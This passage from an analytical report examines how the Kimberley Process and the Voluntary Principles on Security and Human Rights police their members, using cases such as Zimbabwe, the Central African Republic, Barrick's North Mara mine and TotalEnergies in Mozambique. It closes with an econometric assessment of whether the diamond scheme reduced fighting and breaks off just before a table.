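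The Democratic Republic of Congo was chair by June 2011, and when it endorsed further sales, the campaigners walked out in protest in Kinshasa on 23 June. In November, a plenary in Kinshasa allowed the main mining companies at Marange to export under monitoring. Zimbabwe joined the monitoring group in 2012, according to the Kimberley Process' *Working Groups* page. It chaired the scheme in 2023.

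There was a case for supervised exports, because the stones were already leaving through Mozambique, and legal sales at least produced records and might have produced taxes. Yet in 2010 Zimbabwe's finance minister, Tendai Biti, complained that the treasury had not received a single dollar from Marange. The field was also becoming too large for the trade to ignore, and by 2012 Zimbabwe mined about a tenth of the world's diamonds by weight.

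### The Central African Republic, 2013 to 2024

Rebels took the capital of the Central African Republic in March 2013. The KP, then chaired by South Africa, suspended the country on 23 May. This time the case closely matched the KP's definition of conflict diamonds, since armed groups had used diamonds to help pay for overthrowing a government.

Mining continued, and the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision* (2014) reports that members heard at a June 2014 meeting in Shanghai that international shipments had contained Central African diamonds despite the suspension. A review mission visited the Central African Republic in May 2015. The next month, the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on Resumption of Exports of Rough Diamonds* (2015) set out how legal exports could restart. Members would approve mining zones one at a time, once the government controlled them and rebels had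 gone, so that diggers in peaceful districts did not have to wait until the whole country was peaceful.

They eased the ban in this way until 2019, when progress stopped as geopolitical tensions grew, according to ReliefWeb's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*. Mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group had been working for the government since 2018, and members' disagreements now extended well beyond diamonds. The KP lifted the last restrictions at a plenary in Dubai that ended on 15 November 2024. The ban had lasted almost eleven and a half years, though the Kimberley Process (2024) called it "decade-long" in its announcement.

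### Why some countries faced swift action

| Country | What members knew | Chair | Action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of Congo | Exports exceeded possible production | Canada | Removed July 2004, readmitted November 2007 | Two months from the review |
| Ghana | Ivorian rebel diamonds were leaving through it | Russia, then Botswana | Supervised exports from November 2006 | A year from the first report |
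| Venezuela | Mining continued with no legal exports | Russia, Botswana, the European Commission, India | Self-suspension in November 2008 | More than three years |
| Zimbabwe | Smuggling, and killings by police and soldiers | Namibia, Israel, the Democratic Republic of Congo | Monitors, supervised exports, then full trade | Never suspended |
| Central African Republic | Rebels had seized power | South Africa | Suspended May 2013, fully readmitted November 2024 | Two months from the coup |

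Clear statistics were enough to make the case against Congo, but not elsewhere. Venezuela's figures were just as damning, because it had working mines but reported no exports. Questions about Guinea's sudden growth and Lebanon's regular export of more gem-quality stones than it imported were still unresolved when Smillie wrote in 2010.

Members responded faster to UN investigators than to campaigners. They did little about Ghana for almost a year after Global Witness published its evidence, but acted within a month of a UN report that described much the same trade. They could not dismiss the UN as a campaign group, as they could Global Witness. Zimbabwe faced no such pressure, since in July 2008 Russia and China had vetoed Security Council sanctions against it for election violence.

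The chair's attitude mattered too. As chair, Canada's representative went to Brazzaville to get a review, while Namibia's congratulated Venezuela. *Other Facets* complained that chairs, who had only a year in office, tended to leave unpleasant decisions to their successors. In Kinshasa, the chair made the boldest use of the office's power in these cases, and it loosened the scheme.

Allies probably best explain why the KP treated Zimbabwe differently from the governments it removed within two months. Zimbabwe's neighbours had large diamond industries and were prepared to defend it for years in a body where one objection can block a decision. The removed governments had no such protection. Congo mined few diamonds of its own, and the new rulers of the Central African Republic had just taken power by force. Both countries also mattered little to the diamond trade, so buyers lost almost nothing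 by excluding them. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of having allies from the effect of having a lot of diamonds, and Zimbabwe had both.

The KP also had no agreed way to suspend a member until 2008, so it could only send reminders or expel the member. It has still not clearly defined the serious non-compliance that would justify suspension or expulsion, so every case can be argued from the beginning.

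### Smillie's proposal for independent monitors

In 2010 Smillie proposed replacing peer review with inspection by outsiders. A panel of experts would design several models within months, and members would choose one at that year's plenary. A small permanent secretariat would manage the monitoring and check that governments followed the recommendations. Donors would pay into a fund to help governments that wanted to comply but lacked the means. Responses to violations would escalate from assistance and private pressure to public criticism, then to suspension and expulsion.

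He pointed out that other industries already used outside inspectors, including timber, which the Forest Stewardship Council certifies. *Rough Business*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, also called for independent monitoring, and argued that the KP was worth repairing because some 75 jurisdictions had already written it into their laws.

The best evidence for the proposal comes from Côte d'Ivoire, where UN investigators did roughly what Smillie's monitors would have done and discovered what the KP's team had apparently missed. Independent monitors would probably also have spent longer outside Guinea's capital than the two hours the KP's reviewers did. They would have helped much less with Zimbabwe, because the 2009 mission had already described the violations there and the members were unwilling to act. Smillie seems to have recognised this, since he wanted majority voting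 as well as independent monitors.

Governments objected mainly to the cost and the loss of control. In 2006 the United States, Israel and the European Commission had refused any recommendation that might lead to a request for money. This was a false economy if weak controls carried any real risk of another diamond war, since UN peacekeeping in Liberia, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of Congo cost about $2.3 billion in 2009–10 alone. The KP now has the small secretariat that Smillie wanted, but its members still inspect each other.

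### The campaigners who left

After the walkout in Kinshasa, the campaign groups said they would stay in the KP for the time being. Global Witness left in December 2011, a month after members reopened trade from Marange. It cited the failures over Côte d'Ivoire, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Partnership Africa Canada had told members in 2009 that civil society was "not going away" until the KP did its job. It stayed eight more years, changed its name to IMPACT, and left in December 2017, saying the certificates gave consumers false confidence.

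The two groups had helped to found the monitoring group and had paid for most of the early inspections by campaigners, so the KP lost experience as well as reputation when they left. They argued that taking part had become a kind of endorsement, because governments and jewellers could cite the campaigners' presence as evidence that the scheme was sound, while the same governments blocked whatever the campaigners proposed.

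The other members of the Civil Society Coalition, many of them based in African diamond countries, stayed. As observers, they have a place on review teams and access to reports that outsiders cannot read. A group that leaves can still investigate on its own, as Global Witness had always done, but it can no longer compare its findings with what a government has told the inspectors. Groups that stay can also occasionally win concessions, such as the measures against Ghana in 2006.

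It is still not clear which side was right. Neither the departures nor the arguments of those who stayed led members to widen the definition of conflict diamonds. But the groups that stayed have kept their access, and it is hard to identify any KP rule that improved because the other two left.

### Inspection in 2025 and 2026

Participants submitted 54 annual reports for 2025, and the monitoring group finalised six review visit reports during 2026, according to IANS. Visiting each of the 60 participants at least every five years requires an average of 12 visits a year. At six a year, each would be visited only once a decade. A report can appear well after the visit, so one year's count may be misleading, but the pace was no faster in 2013. The KP told the United Nations that it made five review visits and sent one review mission that year.

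Doubling that number would not take many people. Twelve five-day visits a year by teams of five would take 300 working days, not counting travel and writing. That is less than two full-time employees work in a year, and a small amount of work for a trade worth more than $25 billion a year.

The Civil Society Coalition drew attention to excessive force against small-scale miners and to armed conflicts involving KP members in its closing assessment of the December 2026 plenary, IDEX Online reports. Outsiders cannot know whether any of the six teams encountered such problems. Benson says that a team's recommendations almost never become public unless members include them in a plenary's communiqué, and recent plenaries have not produced one.

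## Holding companies to a voluntary code: the Voluntary Principles

The Kimberley Process sends teams to the countries it inspects, but once a company becomes a full member of the Voluntary Principles Initiative (VPI), the other members check on it mainly by reading its reports and listening to its presentations. They keep most of what they learn to themselves. The code gives detailed advice on how a company should deal with the guards, police and soldiers who protect its sites, but members have never agreed on an independent way to find out whether a company follows that advice.

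### What the code asks of a company

The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Governance Rules* (2024) reprint the code, which has three parts: assessing risks, dealing with police and soldiers, and dealing with private guards. Suppose that a company is about to open a gold mine in a district where villagers have long dug for gold themselves. Before deciding how to protect the site, it should assess:

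1. what threatens its staff and property, and whether its own actions could make the threat worse
2. the patterns of violence in the area
3. the human rights records of the local police, soldiers, paramilitaries and security firms
4. whether local prosecutors and courts can hold abusers to account
5. the causes of local conflicts
6. how security forces might misuse any equipment it gives them

The company is supposed to consult campaign groups, other companies and several governments as well as its own security staff. If the police unit stationed nearby has a record of shooting trespassers, the company should learn this before any villagers trespass on its site.

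What it should do next depends on who is protecting the mine:

| Task | Police and soldiers | Private guards |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing people | Use its influence to keep out anyone credibly implicated in abuses | Check the security firm's past, especially its use of excessive force |
| Setting the rules | Explain its policies and express a wish that the forces follow them | Write the code's principles into the contract, where appropriate |
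| Limiting force | Urge them to use force only when strictly necessary and in proportion to the threat | Hold them to the same limit, and to purely defensive work |
| After an incident | Report credible allegations to the government, urge an investigation where appropriate and follow its progress | See that the firm investigates, and that it disciplines the guard or refers the case to the authorities |
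| Last resort | None given | End the contract if there is credible evidence of abuse |

A company can dismiss a private security firm, but police officers take their orders from the government. The company may still help fund and equip them, because governments sometimes expect companies to cover part of the cost of public security, as the code recognises.

The code is weakest where the police or army commit the abuse. The company should report the allegation to the authorities of the country where the mine is and press for a proper resolution, but these may be the same authorities whose officers are accused. If the government does nothing, the code does not require the company to publish the allegation, stop its payments or suspend work.

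The code is not legally binding. Bennett Freeman, a former US official who helped create it, considers it an imperfect and incomplete solution. In *On the 20th anniversary, Bennett Freeman presents his reflections*, he recalls that the founders negotiated it in less than a year and launched it without agreeing how to govern it or hold anyone to account. Members have been trying to fill that gap ever since.

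### Who belongs, and how a company gets in

The VPI's full members are its *participants*, and companies and campaign groups vote alongside governments. In the KP, only governments do. Each of the three groups forms a "pillar". Freeman's figures, those in IHRB's *Moving Beyond Voluntarism* (2022), an essay from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, and the names listed in mid-2026 on the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Who we are* page show how the membership has changed:

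| Year | Governments | Companies | NGOs | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | 32 | 14 | 9 |
| 2022 | 10 | 28 | 12 | 9 |
| 2026 | 10 | 33 | 26 | 11 |

The 2026 list adds up to 80 but leaves out a few recent arrivals. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Activities Report 2025/26* (2026) gives the total as over 75 members and observers, and its *From Global Dialogue to Country-Level Implementation* (2026) gives it as over 80.

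Nearly all the growth in membership since 2020 has come from NGOs, many of them small groups in Africa and Latin America. IMPACT, which left the KP in 2017, is a member of the Voluntary Principles. The number of member companies has barely changed. They include many of the largest Western oil and mining firms, but IHRB pointed out in 2022 that many companies mining cobalt and lithium had not joined, and that companies from some countries had largely stayed out of such discussions.

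The code's introduction names the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Norway, but the Dutch and Norwegian governments are no longer listed as members. More host countries have joined. In March 2026 the Democratic Republic of Congo became the second African country to gain full membership, after Ghana, according to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Latest news and updates*.

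A company that applies today first becomes an "engaged" member, without a vote. During this stage, which normally spans one or two annual plenaries, it has to:

- write a plan for putting the code into practice and get it approved
- report on its progress at least every quarter
- submit a full annual report and give a presentation to the other members
- discuss its risk assessments in a closed session, if the VPI's Steering Committee has serious questions about the plan

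The committee can also gather its own facts about the applicant, and the company can invite it to visit a site. The rules contain no equivalent power to routinely check full members. The VPI therefore has its best chance to investigate a company before it can vote, and the founding companies never had to go through this stage.

### Reports and presentations instead of inspections

Each full member must send the secretariat a report by 30 April on what it did the previous year. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *2024 Annual Reports Highlights* (2025) draws on the 36 reports for 2024 received by August 2025, of which companies wrote 26, NGOs seven and governments three. Companies were much more likely to report than governments, most of which had not done so nearly four months after the deadline.

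A company can meet the reporting guidelines without saying how many people its guards or the local police have injured. It is expected to describe its procedures and give examples. The outcomes of incidents are a suggested but optional addition, subject to the company's concerns about confidentiality, safety, law and politics. The company also chooses the country it writes about.

Outsiders see even less, because a member can keep its report behind a password on the VPI's website, and if it does publish a version, that may differ from the one other members read. After all participants have approved the draft, the secretariat publishes a yearly summary that names nobody. By June 2026, the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *2025 Annual Reports* (2026) page had 18 public reports, 14 of them from companies, and more were due.

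Members also question each other in person. At a plenary in London in 2015 they voted to require a "verification presentation" from every participant, and a company has to give one at least every three years. The whole session lasts 45 to 60 minutes:

1. The company speaks for 15 to 20 minutes, ideally with 10 to 15 slides, on a topic it has chosen itself.
2. It spends 10 to 15 minutes answering two volunteer reviewers, at least one of whom comes from another pillar. They receive the slides a week earlier.
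3. Other members can then ask questions for up to half an hour.

With about 30 full member companies, this adds up to ten presentations a year, or at most seven and a half hours of questioning for an industry that operates on every inhabited continent. Nobody visits the mine, interviews villagers or examines the company's incident log, so the session verifies very little. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Membership Obligations* (2026), which its Board approved in December 2025, use the more accurate name "Implementation Review Presentation". Reviewers who know a mine well could still ask awkward questions, and a company might fix a problem to have something to show.

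### What happens to a complaint about a member

For years, people who lived near a mine could not bring a complaint to the VPI. FIDH's *The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*, a guide from an international federation of human rights groups, explains that only participants could raise concerns about another participant. The two sides had to try direct talks first. If those failed, the Steering Committee had 60 days to decide whether to refer the matter for formal consultations, which could last six months. Either side could then take the matter to the annual plenary.

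In December 2024 the committee, now called the Board, approved a new procedure, the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Compliance Review Process* (2026):

1. An allegation reaches the Board, for example through a member or the secretariat. The Board decides whether it is credible and significant enough to pursue.
2. The Board talks to whomever it considers appropriate.
3. If it wants to go further, it asks whether the alleged conduct, if true, would justify ending the company's membership.
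4. If not, the Board investigates and can set a plan of corrective action with a deadline. A company that misses the deadline goes back to the first step.
5. If the conduct would justify ending membership, the Board investigates and can recommend this to the plenary, which votes.

The Board can now investigate for itself, whereas the old procedure consisted mostly of talks between the two sides. It can also take up an allegation from a non-member, although non-members cannot require it to. But the new procedure sets no time limits for the Board. Under the old one, a company had 30 days to respond to a written complaint.

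The grounds for ending membership mostly concern effort and honesty. They include serious or sustained unwillingness or inability to apply the code, neglecting duties such as paying fees, lying to the VPI, refusing to deal with a problem, and conduct likely to bring the VPI into disrepute. A death at a mine is not in itself a ground for removal. A company whose guards had killed someone could argue that it had trained them properly and investigated the death, and if the Board believed this, the company would keep its membership.

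Companies also have enough votes to block another company's expulsion. If members can't reach consensus, they can vote, and a motion needs the support of 75 per cent of the participants present or represented in each pillar. Excluding engaged members, the 2026 list has nine governments, 30 companies and 20 NGOs. If all of them voted, an expulsion would need 23 companies in favour, so eight companies could block it even if the other 51 participants supported it. With the minimum attendance of 16 companies, five could block it. The 75 per cent rule is still far less restrictive than the KP's consensus rule. The rules also exclude any participant with a relevant financial tie to the accused member.

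The Board has a similar safeguard. Each pillar has four votes, and a motion needs eight of the twelve, including at least two from each pillar. Governments and NGOs together have eight votes, but they cannot open an investigation if all the companies object.

No expulsion appears in the VPI's recent activity reports or news, but an outsider could easily miss one. The Board must keep review documents strictly confidential permanently. The VPI needs a member's permission to publish a document mainly about that member's activities, so a company can block publication of a finding against it. The secretariat removes an expelled member's name from the website, but names also disappear when members resign, and the website does not explain why the Netherlands and Norway are missing. An expelled company can reapply after twelve months.

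The new procedure does give injured people other places to complain. Since January 2026, every member company and NGO has had to offer its own complaints process, based on United Nations guidance. Government members must tell people about other options, such as the offices that mediate complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. A villager shot at a mine can complain to the company that owns it, and in some countries to a government mediator.

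### Police at Barrick's North Mara mine

North Mara is a gold mine in north-west Tanzania. Barrick, a Canadian company and VPI member, has owned a majority stake in its operator since 2019. In November 2022 a group of 21 Tanzanians sued Barrick in Ontario, accusing it of complicity in killings by police guarding the mine. They argued that Barrick had "effective and practical control" over the officers, according to *Barrick says Ontario Superior Court dismisses 2022 Tanzanian security case*. The group later grew to 29. MiningWatch Canada's *Ontario Court of Appeal Rules on Human Rights Case of Tanzanian Plaintiffs* describes their allegations of killings, maimings and torture between 2021 and 2023.

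Barrick had promised, as a VPI member, to apply the code. It also has a policy of zero tolerance for human rights violations by employees, contractors or anyone acting on its behalf, but it did not consider the police to be acting on its behalf. Mining Weekly's *Ontario Court of Appeal dismisses appeal over alleged human rights abuses* reports that evidence filed in the case suggested the police acted independently of the company.

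No court has decided who is right. In November 2024 an Ontario judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and on 7 April 2026 the Court of Appeal agreed that Tanzania was clearly the better place to hear it. The lower court had noted that no one had identified a relevant witness in Ontario, according to Law Times' *Victims of alleged police violence, killings at Barrick mine must litigate case*. The plaintiffs' lawyers said they would take the case to the Supreme Court of Canada, according to *Tanzanians seeking justice for Barrick mine violence take their fight* (2026) by RAID, a British group that investigates companies. RAID called the ruling a serious blow to corporate accountability.

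The ruling leaves the plaintiffs without a court unless they can sue in Tanzania. Rights Action's *Immunity from liability for Canadian corporate giant Barrick Mining* (2026) argues that such a lawsuit is impossible there, saying that nobody has ever brought one despite decades of police violence at the mine. Rights Action is campaigning against Barrick, and the absence of lawsuits could have other causes, such as the cost of lawyers. But a villager would have good reason to be afraid of suing in a Tanzanian court over the conduct of the country's police.

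The dispute over control is awkward for the code as well as for the court. If the police acted independently, North Mara is covered by the code's section on public security, which was written for cases where a company can influence the forces but not command them. Barrick should then have reported credible allegations to the Tanzanian authorities, urged them to investigate where appropriate and monitored their response. It could have satisfied the code by doing this even if the authorities never charged an officer.

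A company may also hesitate to do too much. The code recommends that it vet and train officers, set conditions for its payments and demand the removal of violent officers, but a plaintiff could present these actions as proof that the company controlled the officers. To reassure companies, the VPI's rules state that nobody should use an alleged failure to follow the code to support a legal claim against a participant. Members can agree to this among themselves, but their agreement doesn't commit villagers who never joined.

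Barrick was still on the membership list in mid-2026, and the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *2024 Annual Reports* page includes a report from the company. The Initiative has announced no finding about North Mara in its recent news. Under the confidentiality rules, the public cannot tell whether its Board reviewed the allegations and was satisfied, reviewed them and demanded changes, or never looked at them.

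### Soldiers at a gas site in Mozambique

TotalEnergies, a French oil and gas company and VPI member, leads a gas project on the coast of Cabo Delgado, in northern Mozambique. Islamist insurgents attacked the nearby town of Palma in March 2021, and the company withdrew its staff, leaving Mozambican soldiers to protect the site. In 2024 the news outlet Politico published accounts from survivors who said that in the summer of 2021 soldiers had held civilians in shipping containers at the entrance to the site and killed many of them. The company's local subsidiary said it had no knowledge of such events.

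In November 2025 the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a legal campaign group in Berlin, filed a criminal complaint in France accusing TotalEnergies of complicity in war crimes. The company rejected the accusation. A complaint is a request for prosecutors to investigate, not a finding of guilt.

The alleged killings happened when the company had few people at the site to see them. The code assumes a company can hold regular meetings with local commanders, record allegations and follow them up. A company that has evacuated can do little of this, but before it leaves it can decide what support it will give the soldiers who remain, and on what conditions.

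The VPI responded in Mozambique mainly by working with the government, which had become an engaged member in May 2024. In December 2025 its secretariat joined a week-long mission with officials from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Switzerland and several NGOs. They met extractive companies and the government in Maputo. In Pemba, the capital of Cabo Delgado province, they met the governor, the National Human Rights Commission and local civil society groups. The government repeated its commitment to write a national plan on security and human rights, which the VPI requires of engaged governments.

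The VPI's account of the mission lists these meetings but no findings about any company's site. Companies, officials and campaigners continue to discuss risks in two local working groups, one in the capital and one in Pemba. In March 2026, Mozambique's justice minister addressed the VPI's plenary in London, where TotalEnergies and ExxonMobil sponsored the evening reception.

It may make sense to avoid confronting a government when trying to influence its army. Only Mozambique's government can train, discipline or prosecute its soldiers, and a national plan that changed how they treat civilians would achieve more than expelling a French company. But there was no completed plan at the time of the mission, more than four years after the alleged killings, and plans do little for the families of people who have died.

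### What studies at the sites can measure

Independent research on how companies apply the code would help settle whether North Mara and Cabo Delgado are exceptions. For one study, the consultancy Avanzar interviewed people in Brazil in 2025 from the oil, gas, energy and mining industries, government and civil society. According to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's summary, companies applied the code unevenly and were working amid expanding organised crime, land disputes and tensions with Indigenous communities. Such interviews can show that practice varies between companies, but not whether the companies that apply the code best have fewer shootings.

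Campaigners have also used the code as a standard for judging conduct. The IHRB essay is by a writer who represented Amnesty International when the founders drafted the code in 1999. Between 2003 and 2005 he co-wrote three Amnesty reports that assessed security forces in Nigeria's Niger Delta against it. From 2006 to 2008 he studied two sites in Colombia where companies faced threats from left-wing rebels and right-wing armed groups.

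This experience left him cautious about numbers. A company can easily count the guards it has trained or the meetings it has held with police, but those counts don't measure results. Incident counts can mislead too. Violence may fall because rebels and the government have started peace talks, and complaints may fall because villagers no longer trust the people who receive them. Fewer women may report sexual violence by guards because the guards are behaving better or because women have stopped going out.

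A researcher could deal with some of these problems by comparing, over several years, similar mines that do and don't apply the code. Hospital records and interviews with villagers would help show whether a fall in complaints was real. The study would also need each company's incident records, which the VPI does not require members to publish.

The VPI's training has the same problem. In May 2025 its working group in Ghana taught the code to 21 guards from a new government programme to protect rivers from illegal gold mining. The programme is meant to train 2,000 young people, so the course reached about 1 per cent of them. The VPI reports what the course covered, but not how the guards behaved afterwards.

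### Why Amnesty International left

Campaign groups had asked for stronger checks from early on. Before members adopted their first participation criteria in 2007, Amnesty International and six other NGOs complained that the plenary had failed to finalise them. Amnesty's *NGO Response to the Voluntary Principles Participation Criteria* summarises their demands for robust reporting guidelines and a process for appointing panels to investigate non-compliance and recommend remedies. Members agreed on reporting guidelines but never created the panels. The Board, on which companies hold a third of the votes, now investigates instead.

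Amnesty told the secretariat on 29 May 2013 that it was ending its membership, and announced this on 3 June. Amnesty International (2013) explained that it had been concerned for some years that the VPI had failed to develop "robust accountability systems for member companies". It did not object to the code, which it had helped to write and would keep using. It wanted governments to require companies by law to check for and prevent abuses by their security forces.

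Oxfam America also left. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Oxfam leaves Voluntary Principles for Security and Human Rights multi-stakeholder initiative*, Oxfam was frustrated that more than ten years of discussion had produced no meaningful progress on independent assurance. It thought membership should require these outside checks on whether companies follow the code. It also praised some companies for developing useful indicators on their own, so it did not think every member was using the code as cover.

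Of the seven groups that signed the early complaint, Amnesty, Oxfam America and Human Rights First are no longer members. Human Rights Watch, International Alert and the Fund for Peace are members, as is the Dutch peace organisation PAX. IHRB sees room for some groups to expose abuses and others to work with companies on the ground, and does not think one organisation needs to do both. Human Rights Watch and PAX have tried to keep up public criticism as members, which the rules permit as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

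### Whether confidentiality makes companies more honest

Members defend confidentiality as a way to get companies to talk. The VPI's membership obligations bar members from quoting one another or attributing remarks, to "encourage full and open dialogue". The UK Government (2022) also valued the VPI as an "open and frank forum". A lawyer would understandably object to a mining executive describing a shooting to campaigners who could repeat it in public. If the executive can speak freely, other companies may learn how to prevent similar shootings.

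According to IHRB, companies in the early years wanted to avoid being sued for failing to meet standards that nobody had yet defined, while NGOs wanted someone impartial to judge the companies. Governments seemed to prefer the ambiguity because it gave them no new responsibilities. Attitudes have since changed, at least in public. Nobody disagreed when an executive at a session of the 2022 plenary in Toronto objected to the word "voluntary" and said that the standards became mandatory for a company once it had joined.

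This makes the present level of secrecy harder to defend. If the standards are mandatory for members, it seems reasonable for outsiders to ask which members have met them. The need for candour justifies keeping conversations private, but the VPI also keeps its decisions private. It could announce that a company was under review, that it had been given a deadline, or that the other members had voted it out, without revealing anything the company had said in a meeting.

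As with the KP's confidential review reports, outsiders cannot check how much the private discussions achieve. The VPI's rules may produce real but unpublicised improvements at mines, but may also let companies describe their procedures to sympathetic colleagues for years without changing much. Fourteen companies had published reports for 2025 by June 2026, so at least some are willing to report publicly on their work, though they do not have to include the parts that would require candour.

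Money also complicates the relationship. NGO members must disclose any income they receive from other members, and companies or governments in a dispute normally pay for its mediation. These rules are sensible, because small NGOs could hardly take part otherwise. But an NGO that depends on a mining company for part of its budget is in a weak position to accuse that company of covering up a killing, even in private.

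### Contracts, lenders and certified guards

The code has more force when a lender, buyer or contract requires it. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to companies, reflects the code in its standards for the projects it finances. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *A Standard and a Multistakeholder Initiative* lists several industry standards that include it, such as those of the World Gold Council and the Responsible Jewellery Council. If a company doesn't follow the code, a lender can withhold money and a gold buyer can use another supplier. A mining company can also write the code into its contract with a security firm, which then has a legal duty to follow it.

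Private security firms have a stricter body, the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), which governments, security firms and civil society groups set up in Geneva in 2013 to oversee a code for the industry. It certifies firms, monitors their work and hears complaints from people who say that a member has harmed them. The VPI neither certifies mining companies nor monitors their work, and its procedure gives injured people no right to a hearing. ICoCA is an observer at the VPI and took part in the mission to Mozambique.

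One reason for the difference may be that a certificate is more useful to a security firm than to an oil company, which gives the security firm more reason to accept inspections. Its customers are mining companies, embassies and aid agencies, which have to choose between suppliers and can ask for a certificate. An oil company's customers mostly buy a product that looks the same whoever produced it, and few of them know which soldiers guarded the well.

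A mining company that hires guards only from ICoCA-certified private firms gets outside monitoring of part of its security, which the VPI does not provide. But this would not have helped at North Mara or in Cabo Delgado, where the allegations mainly concern police and soldiers. No equivalent body certifies national police forces.

The VPI responds by admitting host governments as members. The Democratic Republic of Congo must now report every year on several subjects, including how it prevents, investigates and punishes abuses by public and private security forces on its territory. It can choose whether to publish the report.

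## Measuring whether the regime changed anything

The Voluntary Principles Initiative reports on training and meetings, and the Kimberley Process reports on certificates and carats. Neither set of records shows whether fewer people died. Researchers have tried to find out by other means for the Kimberley Process. Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024), in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*, compared fighting in diamond areas with fighting elsewhere in Africa and concluded that the scheme reduced fighting in diamond areas by more than half. But the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended just as the scheme began, and it is hard to separate the scheme's effect from the effect of those wars ending.

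### The claim that conflict diamonds are under 1 per cent

The best-known measure of success is the estimate that conflict diamonds now make up less than 1 per cent of the trade. Davidson traces this estimate to the KP, which drew it from its own statistics. *A blunt tool for a delicate task* (Beevor 2024) gives the fuller version repeated by people in the diamond industry, that the share fell from 4 per cent to 1 per cent.

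Kimberley Process statistics cannot directly measure whether the regime changed anything. They cover parcels certified as free of conflict diamonds, so rebels' diamonds are either missing from them or counted as legal.

The estimate may still be about right. UN investigators thought that rebel diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire were worth up to $23 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of KP members' average annual output between 2004 and 2013, which Binzel and colleagues put at $11.9 billion. For the Central African Republic, Beevor cites estimates that smugglers took out diamonds worth a total of $183 million to $240 million between 2016 and 2020. Even if rebels had supplied all of these diamonds, their average yearly value would have been only 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of the same annual output.

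But the end of the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone would have brought rebel diamonds below 1 per cent of world production even without certificates. Estimates by Andrew Coxon of De Beers, with his arithmetic corrected, put the share at about 3.5 per cent in 1999. Those two countries accounted for 85 per cent of his total. The rest came from the Democratic Republic of Congo and made up about 0.5 per cent of world production. The fall is therefore evidence of the KP's effect only if the KP helped to end those wars.

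The definition of conflict diamonds also keeps the figure low. According to IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, a joint paper by several campaign groups, the KP has officially recognised conflict diamonds in only two places, Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic. Diamonds can leave the category without changing hands. Beevor points out that François Bozizé's rebels had exploited diamonds before they took the Central African capital in 2003. Once he became president, he no longer led a rebel movement, so those diamonds no longer met the definition.

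Some people give the share as 0.2 per cent. This figure may come from a different statistic. Quinn reports in *Domestic actors, 9/11, and diamonds* that the KP covers 99.8 per cent of rough diamond production. The other 0.2 per cent comes from countries outside the scheme, whoever mined it, and the 99.8 per cent can include stones that rebels mined and smugglers laundered.

### Comparing diamond areas with the rest of Africa

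Binzel and colleagues avoid the problem of counting rebel diamonds by counting battles instead:

1. They divide Africa into square cells about 55 kilometres across. After dropping those with very little land or missing data, they have 10,128.
2. They mark the cells where alluvial diamonds could occur. An earlier researcher, Rigterink, had located the rocks that can hold diamonds and followed the rivers up to 600 kilometres downstream. This gives 689 "diamond cells". The economists use geology rather than actual mines because war affects where people dig.
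3. For each year from 1997 to 2013, they record whether a cell had at least one battle between organised armed groups, using a database of political violence called ACLED.
4. They compare the change in diamond cells after 2001 with the change everywhere else.

The last step is a method called *difference-in-differences*. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the KP with any peace that spread across the whole continent. Subtracting the change in the other cells removes that part. The averages in the paper are enough to do the calculation by hand:

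| Period | Diamond cells with a battle in an average year | Other cells | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 8.6% | 3.6% | 5.0 |
| 2002–2005 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 0.7 |
| 2006–2009 | 2.9% | 3.3% | −0.4 |
| 2010–2013 | 4.1% | 5.1% | −1.0 |

Between the first two periods, the share fell by 4.8 percentage points in diamond cells and by 0.5 points elsewhere. The difference is 4.3 points, or about 30 fewer diamond cells with a battle each year. This measures the KP's effect only if the two groups of cells would have changed by the same amount without it.

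The economists' main estimate comes from a regression, which can be written as:

battle = cell effect + year effect + β × (diamond cell in a given period) + error

The cell effect absorbs anything permanent about a place, such as its terrain, and the year effect absorbs anything that affected all of Africa at once. That leaves β, the extra change in diamond cells. It is −5.5 points for 2002–2005, more than half the earlier rate of 8.6 per cent, and −6.5 and −7.2 points for the two later periods.

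The regression's estimate of 5.5 points is larger than the 4.3 in the hand calculation because it measures change from 2001 alone, when the gap between diamond cells and the rest was about a point wider than in the previous four years. With 1997–2000 as the baseline, the regression gives a fall of 4.4 points, about half the original rate. The effect grew after 2009 even though battles became more common in diamond cells, because they increased faster elsewhere.

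Binzel and colleagues issued the study as a discussion paper in 2023 and another version in January 2024. In June 2026 the economics index IDEAS still listed it as a discussion paper.

### Whether the Kimberley Process caused the fall

The scheme formally began in January 2003, but the economists treat 2002 as its first year because participants at a March 2002 meeting agreed that countries able to issue certificates should do so immediately. The others were to try to start by June. But by then Sierra Leone's government had declared its war over, and Angolan soldiers had killed Savimbi. The estimated fall for 2002 alone is 4.2 points, about three-quarters of the average for 2002–2005. Smillie describes even the first six months of 2003 as "very uneven". Much of the fall therefore came before most governments were applying the rules.

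The KP might have had an effect before it started if the talks frightened buyers away. Smillie believes that the negotiations alone helped cut off rebel diamond sales in Angola and Sierra Leone, and so helped end the fighting. Lower prices could also have reduced the fighting, since earlier studies found that alluvial minerals bring more conflict when their prices rise. In *A more formal engagement*, Mitchell (2012) reports that an industry expert remembered some rough diamonds becoming cheaper in Antwerp after the scheme began, because people were scared to buy them. Mitchell calls this evidence anecdotal, and although he had audited two countries for the KP, he considers its power to stop rebels "largely untested". Earlier UN embargoes on diamonds from Angola and Sierra Leone could have frightened the same buyers.

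Binzel and colleagues check whether Angola and Sierra Leone explain the whole result by leaving them out. The estimate for 2002–2005 falls by half, to 2.8 points, and the separate estimates for 2002 and 2003 are too small to distinguish from chance. The choice of 2001 as the starting point also matters more here. The table below gives their main estimates, then the same estimates measured from the average of 1997–2000:

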